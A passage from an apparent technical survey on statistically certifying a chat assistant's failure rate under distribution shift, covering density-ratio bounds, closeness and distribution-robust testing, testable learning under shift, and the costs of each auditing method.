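Their formula can also greatly reduce the number of checks in the group audit of the chat assistant. If the developer can argue that no group will ever exceed 30% of the traffic, the auditor needs 0.3 × 3/0.01 = 90 clean checks per group for the 1% claim, or 900 for ten groups. The worst-group rule requires 2,990 checks because it allows for a single group making up all the traffic.

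### One audit for several environments

Wu and colleagues study how far one sample can be used to estimate the failure rate, to within ε, in each of m environments, such as countries or customers with different mixes of requests. If the environments have no inputs in common, results from one give no information about another, and they prove that any method needs on the order of m/ε² checks. Finding only the highest of the m failure rates requires the same order of checks.

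Overlap reduces the cost. The auditor chooses a single distribution A that covers all the environments and draws her whole sample from it. To estimate the failure rate in environment i, she multiplies each outcome by P_i(x)/A(x), so that inputs which are more common there count for more. Then she splits the sample into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages, which keeps a few heavily weighted inputs from distorting the result. This takes on the order of

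(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

checks, where δ is the allowed risk of error. V measures how well a single distribution can cover all the environments. For each possible A, the auditor finds the environment with the largest χ² divergence from A, and V is the smallest value that she can achieve by choosing A well. Wu and colleagues also show that the factor log m is unavoidable in general, because all m estimates have to be right at once. For infinitely many environments, the auditor can use a finite list such that each one is within ε/2 of something on the list in total variation.

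Suppose an assistant serves five countries. In each one, 80% of requests come from a common pool and 20% concern matters that never come up in the other four. V is then about 0.56. Ignoring the logarithm, measuring all five failure rates takes about 1.6 times as many checks as measuring one, rather than five times.

The 1/ε² factor is a problem for rare failures, since it is already 10,000 at a margin of one percentage point. A zero-failure audit with a well-chosen A needs far fewer checks. If the auditor draws four-ninths of her sample from the common pool and one-ninth from each country's local requests, no request is more than 1.8 times as likely in any country as in the audit. So Γ = 1.8, and 538 checks with no failures support the 1% claim for all five countries and for any mixture of them. Auditing each country separately would take 1,495 checks.

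Both calculations require the auditor to know how the environments differ. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of every distribution, which is realistic for environments built from a test generator but not for five countries' worth of free text. (They also prove that finite tests can't certify claims about every single input, which is a separate matter for later.)

### Letting the opponent choose the set

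A developer who chooses the plausible set has an incentive to make it small. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the defense choose it when American prosecutors use software as evidence. The paper focuses on programs that analyze DNA mixtures. Such a program estimates how much more likely the DNA from a crime scene is if the defendant contributed to it than if a random person did. More than 20 factors affect its performance, including the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. Published validation studies may not resemble the case in court, and they aren't always independent. The head of the company that makes one program, TrueAllele, co-authored seven of eight studies of it.

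Under the proposal, the defense picks a family of input distributions and a standard of performance, and the program passes only if it meets the standard on every distribution in the family. If the sample in the case has two contributors and 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, one distribution could be all test samples with those features. Another could be two-person samples processed on the same make of laboratory equipment, and a third could be two-person samples in which one person contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other.

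This rule requires every group to pass, so the defense doesn't need to correct for testing several groups. Abebe and colleagues specify that the program also fails if a group is too small to estimate its performance with confidence. This rightly requires evidence that the program works, but it is a demanding standard. If the error rate must be below 1% at 95% confidence, a group of 100 test samples with no errors would still fail, because the upper bound is 3%. A public database they mention has several hundred mixtures in total.

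The defense could abuse its choice by picking only a sample that the program is known to get wrong. Abebe and colleagues rely on the rules of evidence to prevent this, since the prosecution can ask the court to exclude irrelevant tests. They acknowledge that a family with too many or too specific distributions would rule out all statistical software. Auditors of a chat assistant have no judge to decide which tests are relevant, but a regulator or a large customer could choose the tests, as the defense does in court.

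### The smallest shift that overturns the claim

The auditor can also leave the size of the plausible set to her readers and report how large a shift the claim can survive. If U is the upper confidence bound on R_P and t is the claimed limit, the three bounds reach t when

- Γ = t/U,
- the total variation distance is t − U, or
- χ² = (t − U)²/(U(1 − U)).

For a claim of "fewer than 1%", this gives:

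| Clean checks | U | Γ | Total variation distance | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.006 | 0.00006 | 0.0000004 |
| 1,500 | 0.200% | 5.0 | 0.0080 | 0.032 |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 10.0 | 0.0090 | 0.081 |

An audit of 300 inputs allows almost no shift, because the auditor chose a sample just large enough to support the claim when P and Q are equal. An audit of 3,000 would still support the claim if every failing input became ten times as common. The allowed total variation distance, however, can never exceed 0.01, no matter how large the audit is.

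Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann propose a similar measure for statistical findings in general. They find the smallest distribution shift that would reverse a finding, measured by its Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and report s = e^(−D). A stable finding has s near 0, and a fragile one has s near 1. For the audit with 3,000 clean checks, D is about 0.014 and s is 0.986, so the finding looks extremely fragile. But that shift makes the failing inputs ten times as common while leaving the proportions among all the others unchanged, which is an unusual way for traffic to change. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann warn that worst-case analyses are often too pessimistic for this reason.

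They suggest letting only one named variable shift and keeping the distribution of everything else fixed given that variable. Suppose only the share of medicine questions can change. With failure rates of 0.1% for recipes and 4% for medicines, the overall rate reaches 1% when that share rises from 10% to about 23%. In a real audit, the auditor would use upper bounds for both rates. A developer can judge the statement "the claim fails if more than 23% of requests concern medicines" much more easily than a divergence of 0.014, and can monitor that share after launch.

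### Where Γ comes from

The main objection to this approach is that the auditor assumes Γ and never observes it. A developer who wants to pass can assume Γ = 2 and describe that choice as cautious. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023) argue in *Calibrated inference* that it is hard to choose the right set of distributions for worst-case methods in general, because the size of the shift is usually unknown.

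The objection is correct, but it applies even more strongly to ignoring shift. A developer who uses October's audit to make a claim about December without mentioning shift has assumed Γ = 1, which is almost certainly false. If the developer states Γ = 5, critics can at least use data to challenge that number.

The auditor can partly check Γ by category. If no single input is more than Γ times as likely in use as in the audit, no category is either. So if she assumed Γ = 2 and medicine questions have gone from 10% of requests in the audit to 30% in use, her assumption was wrong. She needs only to label the inputs for this check, not grade the responses. She can also use past traffic to judge whether a value of Γ is plausible, much as Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest comparing a hypothetical shift with measured differences between national surveys. If no topic's share has more than doubled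 from one month to the next in two years, Γ = 5 is a reasonable assumption for next month, though not for a launch in a new country.

But category ratios can only rule out a value of Γ, not confirm it, because some questions within a category can have a higher ratio than the category as a whole. In the drug-interaction example, the ratio was 1 for all medicine questions together but 3 for questions about interactions.

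Jeong and Rothenhäusler try to avoid the assumption by treating the shift as random. In their model, many small accidents in data collection raise or lower the probabilities of events without favoring any direction. The variance of every average then grows by the same factor, which the analyst can estimate from how much several reasonable analyses of the same data disagree. This model suits unintended errors but doesn't suit a safety audit very well, because an audit that finds no failures has an observed variance of zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Changes in what users ask also aren't random. If someone posts a prompt online that makes the assistant explain how to poison a neighbor, requests of the kind that fail become more common.

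How credible a given Γ is therefore depends on the system. For a reactor with a fixed list of emergencies, engineers can debate how often each one occurs and run extra tests where they are unsure. Much the same is true of an assistant that takes orders from a menu. For an open chat assistant, Γ = 5 may fairly describe how ordinary requests change from month to month, but no finite Γ is credible for prompts that people invent after the audit to break the assistant. The developer can either include those prompts in τ, which requires showing that they will stay well below 1% of traffic, or explicitly exclude them from the claim.

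## Tests that abstain when their assumptions fail

Total variation distance counts every difference between two months' inputs, although most have nothing to do with whether the assistant fails. The failure rate is the probability that a user sends an input on which the assistant fails. The auditor doesn't know which inputs those are, but she may be able to narrow down the possible sets of failing inputs and compare the months only on those sets.

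Suppose she knows that the assistant loses track of earlier instructions in long conversations, so that it fails on every conversation above some length and on no shorter one. She doesn't know that length. The longest of her 300 October conversations had 6,000 words and was harmless, so the assistant can only fail on longer ones. She measures the length of 3,000 random December conversations without grading them and finds that 12 have more than 6,000 words. The upper confidence bound on the share of such conversations is 0.65%, so the claim of "fewer than 1%" holds for December too, however much the two months differ in other ways.

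If 200 of the 3,000 had been that long, she could not have concluded anything about the failure rate without more grading, and she should have said so. Computer scientists have designed tests that do the same for more complicated rules. They check only the features of the inputs that could change the conclusion and abstain if the check fails.

### Distances that depend on a class of rules

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that a developer trains on some users' email and then gives to a new user. Total variation distance is hard to estimate and stricter than this problem requires, so they use a distance based on a class of rules, each of which answers yes or no for every input. The distance is the largest difference, across rules in the class, between how often a rule answers yes under one distribution and how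 often it does under the other (they double it, which makes no difference here). Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, call this largest difference the fooling distance. For the class of all possible rules, it equals total variation distance.

If some rule in the class says yes on exactly the failing inputs, then

R_Q ≤ R_P + fooling distance.

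Suppose an automatic labeler records 50 yes-or-no features of each conversation, such as whether it mentions a drug or a child. The auditor believes that some combination of at most three features, each either present or absent, determines which conversations fail. There are about 160,000 such combinations. With about 3,300 inputs from each month, she can estimate the frequency of every combination in both months to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence overall, and therefore every difference between the months to within 10 points. The general closeness test from earlier would need more than 200 billion inputs, ignoring constants, to detect a distance of 0.1 across all 2^50 possible feature lists.

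A margin of 10 points is too wide to support a 1% claim. To reduce it to half a point, she needs about 1.3 million inputs from each month. A busy service has that many, and nobody has to grade them. She also doesn't need the extra inputs that tolerant testing requires, because she measures the distance itself and can accept a small seasonal change.

The required number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. Bun and colleagues give the general rate as v/ε², where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For a finite class, v is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. If the class contained every rule that a computer program of up to 1,000 bits can compute, the same calculation as before shows that about 140,000 inputs from each month would be enough for a margin of 10 points. But the auditor would have to try roughly 2^1000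 programs to find the one with the largest difference.

In practice she would train a classifier to tell the months apart, as in the comparison of embeddings. Ben-David and colleagues show that the error of the *best* classifier in the class gives the distance exactly. But finding it is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so they use good classifiers that may not be the best, and these can't rule out a shift.

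### Errors that no comparison of inputs can reveal

The bound above assumes that one rule in the class describes the failures perfectly. Ben-David and colleagues drop this assumption for their spam filter. Let h be the trained filter and h* the filter in the class with the lowest combined error on the old and new users' email, and call that combined error λ. Their proof has three steps:

1. On the new user's email, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of messages on which h and h* disagree.
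2. That share differs from the corresponding share on the old users' email by at most D, the largest such difference for any two filters in the class.
3. On the old users' email, h and h* disagree at most as often as one of them is wrong, so at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

The developer can estimate D from unlabeled email and the old error from labeled email, but can't measure λ without labels from the new user. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and the old users didn't, λ may be large even if everyone's inbox looks the same. λ therefore measures the change that the covariate shift assumption rules out, as well as how well any filter in the class can do. For a safety claim of 1%, a λ of 2% already makes the bound useless. (The same approach works for graded errors, such as how far a dose is from the correct one.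 *Domain Adaptation* defines a version of the distance for arbitrary measures of loss.)

### Checking moments

The auditor can also compare moments, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs' features. Suppose a program scores how unusual each request is, scaled so that October's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the assistant fails when the score is above 4 or below −4. Then (x/4)^8 is at least 1 for every score x where the assistant fails and at least 0 for every other score, so the failure rate is at most the average of x^8 divided by 4^8. October's average of x^8 is 105, so if December's is no higher, at most 105/65,536, or about 0.16%, of December's requests fail. This bound holds even if December's scores don't follow a bell curve.

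*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) uses this idea to check whether a learning algorithm's output can be trusted. Its main case is the halfspace, a rule that computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Fast algorithms can find a nearly optimal halfspace even when some labels are wrong, but only if the inputs follow a known distribution, such as the standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction). No finite sample can establish that inputs are Gaussian in total variation.

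Their tester compares only low-degree moments with those of a Gaussian. This is enough because a polynomial can approximate any halfspace closely on such inputs, and the average of a polynomial depends only on moments. The tester first discards inputs with very large values, since a few of those could make the moments infinite. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan require two things of the tester and the learning algorithm together:

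- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester should usually accept.
- It should be unlikely that the tester accepts and the algorithm's output is still bad.

Testing and learning a halfspace over d features takes time about d^(1/ε⁴), compared with d^(1/ε²) for learning alone, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponents. Both are polynomial in d for a fixed ε, whereas testing whether d binary features are uniform, to within a small total variation distance, takes about 2^(d/2) samples.

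The method isn't efficient for every class. Monotone functions, in which adding a feature never changes the answer from yes to no, can be learned under the uniform distribution in time of about 2^√d. But Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any algorithm that also tests its assumption needs time exponential in d. They prove the same for convex sets under the Gaussian distribution.

### Learning that certifies its error under shift

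Rubinfeld and Vasilyan assume that the labeled examples come from the distribution on which the rule will be used. An auditor with October's grades and December's ungraded inputs has a different problem, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) address in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their algorithm receives labeled examples from one distribution and unlabeled inputs from another, and either rejects or returns a rule. If it returns a rule, that rule must, with high probability, have an error of at most ε on the second distribution, whatever that distribution is. If the two distributions are equal, the algorithm must usually return a rule.

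One method checks that the moments of the labeled inputs match those of the deployment inputs, then fits a polynomial to the labeled examples. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so matching moments ensure that a polynomial that fits well on the labeled distribution also fits well on the deployment distribution.

Another method generalizes the conversation length example. The labeled examples leave the answer uncertain for some inputs. The algorithm counts how many new inputs fall in this uncertain region and rejects if there are too many. This works efficiently for a halfspace whose boundary passes through the center of the data, because the algorithm can locate the boundary precisely enough to make the uncertain region small.

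Rare failures are harder because a halfspace that labels almost no audited input "fail" leaves the audit with almost no information about where the boundary lies. Klivans and colleagues prove that the second method alone can then need a number of samples exponential in d. When every label in a large sample is the same, as in a clean audit, they switch to moments and certify that the rare label will stay rare under the new distribution.

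However, the certificate requires d^(O(log(1/ε))) labeled examples. If the exponent were exactly ln(1/ε), 50 features and ε = 1% would require about 67 million examples. The certificate also requires the audited inputs to be Gaussian. If no halfspace fits the labels perfectly, the guaranteed error rises by a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid that. For monotone functions and convex sets, the running time is again exponential in d.

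*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that output numbers. For a network with one hidden layer and smooth S-shaped units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and meet a condition on their moments. For more general networks, the bound on the running time is exponential in a quantity that doubles with each added layer. The algorithm also requires a limit on how large the correct outputs in deployment can be, and the paper proves that some such limit is necessary. The algorithm trains its own network, so it can't certify one that a developer has already built.

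### Accept, reject or abstain

In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) extended abstention to property testing, the task of deciding whether a function has a given property or is far from every function that has it. Suppose a triage tool takes d yes-or-no symptoms as input and decides whether to send the patient to hospital. A hospital might require the tool to be monotone, meaning that an additional symptom never cancels a referral.

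A tester can run the tool on any list of symptoms, and it also receives the tool's decisions on real patients. The tool is ε-far from monotone if its decisions differ from those of every monotone function on more than a share ε of real patients. If all lists of symptoms are equally likely, a tester can distinguish such a tool from a monotone one with about √d queries. If they aren't, this tester's answer can't be relied on. A tester that works under any distribution needs exponentially many queries in d, and so does checking that the lists are equally likely.

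A distribution-robust tester may answer "accept", "reject" or "abstain". With probability at least 3/4, which repetition can raise, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the function has the property, the tester doesn't reject.
- **Soundness.** If the function is ε-far from the property under the real distribution, the tester doesn't accept.
- **Assertiveness.** If the real distribution satisfies the tester's assumption, the tester doesn't abstain.

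Without the third condition, a tester could satisfy the definition by always abstaining. The suitability filter described earlier can also abstain by returning "inconclusive", but it can wrongly return "suitable" when its assumption about the classifier's confidence fails. A distribution-robust tester's "accept" has to be reliable even when the tester's assumptions fail.

If the test accepts, the hospital can be confident that the tool behaves like a monotone function on all but a share ε of its real patients. A rejection means that the tool isn't exactly monotone, but the violation may involve combinations of symptoms that no patient ever has.

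Chen and colleagues build most of their testers from simpler ones they call distribution-picky. A picky tester must accept when the function has the property and the inputs also follow the reference distribution, and it must reject when the function is far from the property. To make a distribution-robust tester, they run the picky tester repeatedly on both real inputs and inputs drawn from the reference distribution. If it accepts about equally often on both, they report its majority answer. Otherwise, they abstain.

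This satisfies all three conditions. If the function has the property, the picky tester usually accepts on the reference inputs, so the final answer usually isn't "reject". If the function is far from having the property on the real inputs, the tester usually rejects on them, so the final answer usually isn't "accept". If the real inputs follow the reference distribution, the two sets of runs are equivalent and their results agree.

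### A tester for a small number of ranges

A dosing tool takes a patient's weight, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and says whether the standard dose is safe. The manufacturer says that the answer is yes in at most k = 3 ranges of weight. Chen and colleagues' tester for this property, which they call a union of k intervals, works as follows for ε = 0.1:

1. Set a small distance ρ = ε²/(64k), which is about 0.00005. If the scale runs from 0 to 200 kg, this is about 10 grams.
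2. Draw many weights evenly from the whole scale. For each one, draw a second weight at random within ρ of it, and ask the tool about both. Record the share of pairs that get different answers.
3. Do the same starting from real patients' weights.
4. Accept if both shares are at most kρ(1 + ε/8), which is about 0.0158%, and otherwise reject.
5. Repeat these steps with evenly drawn weights in place of the real ones, and abstain if the tester accepts at a different rate.

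The limit in step 4 comes from counting edges. The two weights in a pair can get different answers only if an edge of a range lies between them. For evenly drawn weights, each edge contributes ρ/2 to the share of such pairs. Three ranges have at most six edges, so the share is at most 3ρ, or about 0.0156%. The factor 1 + ε/8 allows for sampling error. Chen and colleagues prove that if both true shares are at most kρ(1 + ε/4), some function with at most three ranges matches the tool on at least a share 1 − ε of real patients. Roughly, the first share limits how many ranges remain after smoothing away tiny gaps, and the second limits how many patients the smoothing affects.

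The tester checks the distribution of patients only near the edges. If every patient weighs between 60 and 61 kg and the tool's answer doesn't change in that range, the tester accepts, even though the real distribution is almost as far as possible from the even one in total variation. But if the tool's answer changes at exactly 50 kg and many nurses round weights to 50, half of the pairs starting from 50 kg get different answers. The tester then rejects on the real weights and accepts on the evenly drawn ones, so it abstains, although the tool has only three ranges.

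The number of queries is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and doesn't grow with k, but the constant is large. The tester has to detect a relative increase of a few percent in a share of 0.0156%. By a rough calculation, that takes at least 40 million pairs for ε = 0.1. A program can query a dosing formula that many times, but a pharmacist couldn't check all the answers.

### Where abstaining saves work

The table compares what testing requires when the distribution is known, when the tester may abstain, and when the tester must answer correctly under any distribution. It omits constants and logarithmic factors and, in entries without ε, the dependence on ε.

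| Property and access | Known distribution | May abstain | Any distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunctions, queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | d^(1/3) |
| Unions of k intervals, queries | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | At least √k |
| Halfspaces, queries | Independent of d | At most d^(2/3) | d |
| Halfspaces, random samples only | √d | At least d^(2/3) | d |
| Monotone functions, queries fixed in advance | √d | Between 2^(d^(1/4)) and 2^(√d) | Exponential in d |

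A conjunction is true when every condition on a list holds, such as "adult, not pregnant and no kidney disease". With a million features, Chen and colleagues' tester for conjunctions under the uniform distribution still needs about 1/ε queries, while a tester that works under any distribution needs about 100. The gap widens as the number of features grows.

Another version uses only random samples, about log d of them. For ε = 0.1, the tester compares the tool's answers with every conjunction of up to eight conditions and accepts if one nearly matches. If none does, the tool could still be a longer conjunction. Under the uniform distribution, though, any eight conditions hold together for only one input in 256. A longer conjunction and its first eight conditions would then both be false on almost every input, so they would nearly match and the tester would already have accepted. The tester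 therefore rejects, unless some eight conditions hold together on more than about 0.9% of the real inputs, in which case it abstains.

In a hospital, the tester would often abstain. Most patients aren't pregnant, don't have kidney disease and lack many other diagnoses, so some set of eight conditions will hold for far more than 0.9% of them. Assertiveness guarantees an answer only under the reference distribution, so it doesn't limit how often a tester abstains on real data.

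The savings for halfspaces are mostly theoretical so far. In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), Chen and colleagues reduce the number of queries from about d to d^(2/3), but their full bound is d^(2/3)/ε^38. For ε = 0.1, this is below d only when d exceeds 10^114. They say they didn't try to optimize the dependence on ε.

Even when it may abstain, a monotonicity tester that chooses all its queries in advance can need exponentially many queries or samples. Chen and colleagues construct functions that violate monotonicity in a few small regions, which uniformly drawn inputs almost never hit but inputs in real use often do. Distinguishing these functions from monotone ones under the uniform distribution takes such a tester at least 2^(Ω(d^(1/4))) queries or samples. Chen and colleagues leave open whether polynomially many would be enough for a tester that chooses each query after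 seeing earlier answers.

A slight change in the inputs can also make a good test fail. If inputs follow the standard Gaussian, a tester can recognize halfspaces from about √d labeled samples. Its statistic is as large as possible for a halfspace and falls when the labels are noisy. Chen and colleagues stretch the distribution slightly in one direction and use a noisy halfspace that points the same way. The stretch raises the statistic, the noise lowers it, and the two effects cancel. Detecting the stretch would take on the order of d samples. They prove that a tester that has to work for every Gaussian with slightly different variances and correlations needs at least on the order of d^(2/3) samples, however small the allowed change. A test designed for October's inputs may therefore not work in December, even if an auditor sees only a small difference between the two.

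These bounds may change soon. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a nearly finished draft and asked for improvements, it claimed that a tester with adaptive queries needs only about log d queries for halfspaces, and that a tester with only random samples needs at least on the order of d samples. They hadn't verified either claim and list both as conjectures.

### What separates these tests from an audit of a language model

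These papers prove theorems about mathematical functions and report no application to a language model.

One obstacle to using distribution-robust testers is that they must evaluate the function at many inputs. If the function labels a chat assistant's replies as harmful or harmless, each evaluation requires running the assistant and grading its reply. The theory counts these queries but typically allows thousands or millions, and grading is the auditor's main expense.

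The properties are also exact, and abstaining doesn't help with the simplest safety property, "never fails", which only one function has. To test whether the assistant is within 1% of that function in real use, the auditor can grade about 300 random deployment outputs and apply the zero-failure bound, which holds under any distribution. Distribution-robust testing can save work for more complicated properties, such as monotonicity in a triage tool, but the auditor of a chat assistant usually wants to know how often it does harm.

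Klivans and colleagues' setting is closer to hers because it requires grades only from October. But their guarantees hold only if the failures follow a simple rule in features the auditor can measure and October's inputs follow a distribution such as the Gaussian. Nobody has shown that harmful replies form a halfspace or a small decision tree in any set of features, and a new jailbreak could create failures that no rule on her list describes.

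An auditor can still copy the form of these tests. When she reports October's result, she can list the input features she thinks could change it, set a limit for each, and commit to grading a new sample if December's inputs exceed any limit. Checking the limits requires no grading, but December's inputs can pass even when the failure rate has risen because of a feature she left off the list, such as the share of drug-interaction questions.

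## Comparing the costs of the methods on one example

To choose between these methods, an auditor can work out what each would cost for the same claim. Suppose a developer wants to say, with 95% confidence, that an assistant fails on fewer than 1% of requests, and that the requests come in a million types. (An assistant that handles standard forms might have that many. Open chat has far more.)

### The price of an audit

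In this example, each audited output costs $20 and each unaudited input costs $0.001, which pays for a program to assign the input to a type. Both prices are illustrative. Published prices for human grading differ by a factor of about a thousand. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents for a person to judge whether a TikTok comment was hateful. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI systems on professional work, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one piece of work, at a cost of $86. At that rate, $20 buys about 25 minutes, which seems reasonable for a pharmacist to read a long conversation and look up the doses.

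Prices per item leave out the cost of preparing the graders. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which evaluates the safety of mental-health conversations, lists 218 hours of human work as its largest cost, including time spent calibrating experts and training reviewers. One grader per output may also be too few. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same chatbot reply.

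The price for unaudited inputs is more certain. GPT-5.2 labeled the TikTok comments for about $0.001 each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that summarizes conversations and sorts them by topic, and estimates its cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $0.0005 each.

### The cost of each method

For the closeness tests, the auditor splits the 1% equally between the failure rate in the audit and any shift the test misses. She shows that R_P is at most 0.5%, which takes 598 checks without a failure, and that the distance between audit and deployment inputs is at most 0.005.

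| Method | Clean audits | Unaudited inputs | Cost | Assumption about the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random audit of live use | 299 | None | $5,980 | None, for the period sampled |
| Closeness test, ten categories | 598 | 126,000 from each source | $12,200 | Failure rates within categories stay the same |
| Density ratio bound, Γ = 5 | 1,497 | None | $29,900 | No input becomes more than five times as common |
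| Any mixture of ten groups | 2,990 | None | $59,800 | Failure rates within groups stay the same |
| Closeness test, a million types | 598 | 40 million from each source | $92,000 | Failure rates within types stay the same |

Every method except the random audit also assumes that the assistant behaves in use as it did in the audit. The two closeness tests add a second risk of error, because the test itself can be wrong. If the auditor keeps the combined risk at 5% and splits it equally between the audit and the test, the audit needs 736 inputs instead of 598, and the test needs more inputs too.

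The larger audits are also harder to pass. An assistant with a 0.02% failure rate in every group has a 94% chance of completing 299 checks without a failure, a 74% chance with 1,497 checks, and a 55% chance with 2,990.

### How reliable the 40 million figure is

Comparing a million types takes far more data than most studies of real use have had. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, which is roughly 3% of the number the auditor would need from a single month.

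The figure comes from the formula √k/ε² with its unknown constant set to one, so it gives only the order of magnitude. It also depends on how distance is defined. Chan and colleagues state the same rate for the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Using their definition changes ε from 0.005 to 0.01, which makes the figure 10 million.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives the constant for a simpler problem, in which the auditor knows that all k types were equally common in the audit. If she accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, the best possible test needs about

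(1.645 + 1.645) × √(2k)/(2ε)²

inputs, where 1.645 is the normal value for a 5% risk and ε is the total variation distance. For a million types and ε = 0.005, that is 47 million. If she has to learn the audit proportions from a log as well, a rough calculation doubles the number and applies it to both sources.

Constants from proofs can be much less accurate. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in their paper on counting matches that 60 million inputs are enough for their test to accept three times out of four when the types are equally common. Kipnis's formula gives 19 million for the same risk of error.

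The plain rate also assumes a fixed, fairly high risk of error. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) includes that risk in the formula for closeness testing. With constants still at one, a 5% risk raises the 40 million to 86 million. The paper also covers samples of unequal size, and its result implies that a huge log of October inputs wouldn't help much here. Even if the auditor knew October's distribution exactly, she would need on the order of √k/ε² inputs from December.

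So a test that only has to accept months that are exactly alike probably needs between 40 million and 100 million inputs from each source. To accept a harmless change of up to 0.0025 and still reject at 0.005, she needs about 760 million by the tolerant testing formula.

### Ten categories instead of a million types

If the auditor compares only the shares of ten categories, √k falls from 1,000 to about 3.2. She then needs about 126,000 inputs from each source, which cost about $253 in total. The formula gives about 350,000 at a 5% risk of error and about 170,000 with the tolerance for harmless changes. Neither refinement changes the budget much, because almost all of the $12,200 is spent on the 598 audits.

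She can reduce that cost by splitting the 1% unequally. If she shows that R_P is at most 0.8% and the distance at most 0.002, she needs 373 audits and about 790,000 inputs from each source, for a total of about $9,000. This is less than a third of the cost for Γ = 5 and less than a sixth of the cost for ten groups. (The same idea lowers the cost for a million types to about $59,500.)

The saving depends on the failure rate within each category staying the same, which the group method also assumes. That rate can change when the mix of requests inside a category changes, as with the drug-interaction questions, or when the users change. Weilnhammer and colleagues had AI models play users with conditions such as psychosis and mania, and healthy users who wanted the same six kinds of things from the chatbot. The replies to the healthy users were significantly less concerning. An assistant's failure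 rate can therefore rise if a larger share of its users are vulnerable, even if the proportion of requests in each category stays the same.

The closeness test can use much narrower categories, though, which makes a change inside a category less likely to go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues base their cost estimate on ten broad topics divided into 100 narrower ones and then into 1,000. Comparing all 1,000 takes about 1.3 million inputs from each source and brings the total cost to about $14,500. With the group method, 1,000 groups would require 299,000 audits and cost almost $6 million.

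The auditor can also allow for some change inside the categories. If requests inside a category may become up to three times as common relative to the rest of that category, then

R_Q ≤ 3 × R_P + distance between the category shares.

With an allowed distance of 0.002, she needs 1,122 clean audits instead of 373. The group method needs 8,980 for the same allowance.

Sorting errors weaken the test. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned the right broad topic to 94% of ordinary requests and 84% of harmful or inappropriate ones. If Clio correctly sorts only 84% of the requests in a growing category, a real increase of 0.6 percentage points can look like 0.5 points. The auditor should compensate by setting the allowed distance somewhat lower, which has little downside with so few categories.

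### Choosing a method

If the auditor can read deployment outputs, she should audit a random sample of them. This takes half as many audits as the closeness test in the table. It also doesn't require comparing inputs and, as Manoharan showed for power grids, is valid for any deployment distribution. An auditor who can collect 126,000 inputs from real use can usually also collect 299 outputs.

The closeness test looks better when the developer wants to renew an old claim. If the auditor has already checked 598 October outputs and sorted October's inputs, comparing ten categories in December costs $126 more, while a new random audit costs $5,980. But the new audit would also detect a change in the assistant's behavior or in the requests within a category, which seems worth a few thousand dollars for a claim about safety. The comparison is more useful between audits, for deciding whether the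 next one should come early.

**Closeness testing is worth the resources it takes when a program can sort deployment inputs but nobody may read them.** A company might let its supplier count topics in its employees' conversations without showing anyone the text. The supplier could audit conversations from customers who gave permission and test whether the company's mix of topics matches the mix in those conversations. Clio shows that this is practical, since most of its output consists of topics and counts. However, it leaves out topics with too few distinct users to protect their privacy, so a new and dangerous kind of request could be missing from the counts.

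Before launch, the developer has no deployment inputs and can only use a robustness check. If the developer can justify a value of Γ, a density ratio bound usually requires fewer audited samples. If they can't, but failure rates within named groups are likely to be stable, the group method covers any mixture of those groups.

Earlier versions of a product provide some evidence about Γ. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that changing inputs alone altered the failure rate by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Some inputs may have become more than 2.5 times as common, but the safety claim depends on the failure rate. For a routine update, Γ = 5 therefore allows for about twice the largest change they found. A developer willing to use Γ = 2.5 would need 748 audits, which would cost $14,960. This evidence doesn't apply to a launch in a new market.

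Estimating density ratios from data is less promising than assuming a limit. In *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a certificate that worked without the true ratios needed far more samples than one that used them, and the method certified nothing on the study's one real dataset.

### How the ranking changes

The next table shows the cost for other thresholds, with the same prices and the threshold again split equally for the closeness tests.

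| Threshold | Random audit | Closeness, ten categories | Γ = 5 | Ten groups | Closeness, a million types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $580 | $1,180 | $2,980 | $5,800 | $2,270 |
| 1% | $5,980 | $12,200 | $29,900 | $59,800 | $92,000 |
| 0.1% | $59,900 | $145,000 | $300,000 | $599,000 | $8.1 million |
| 0.01% | $599,000 | $3.7 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million | $801 million |

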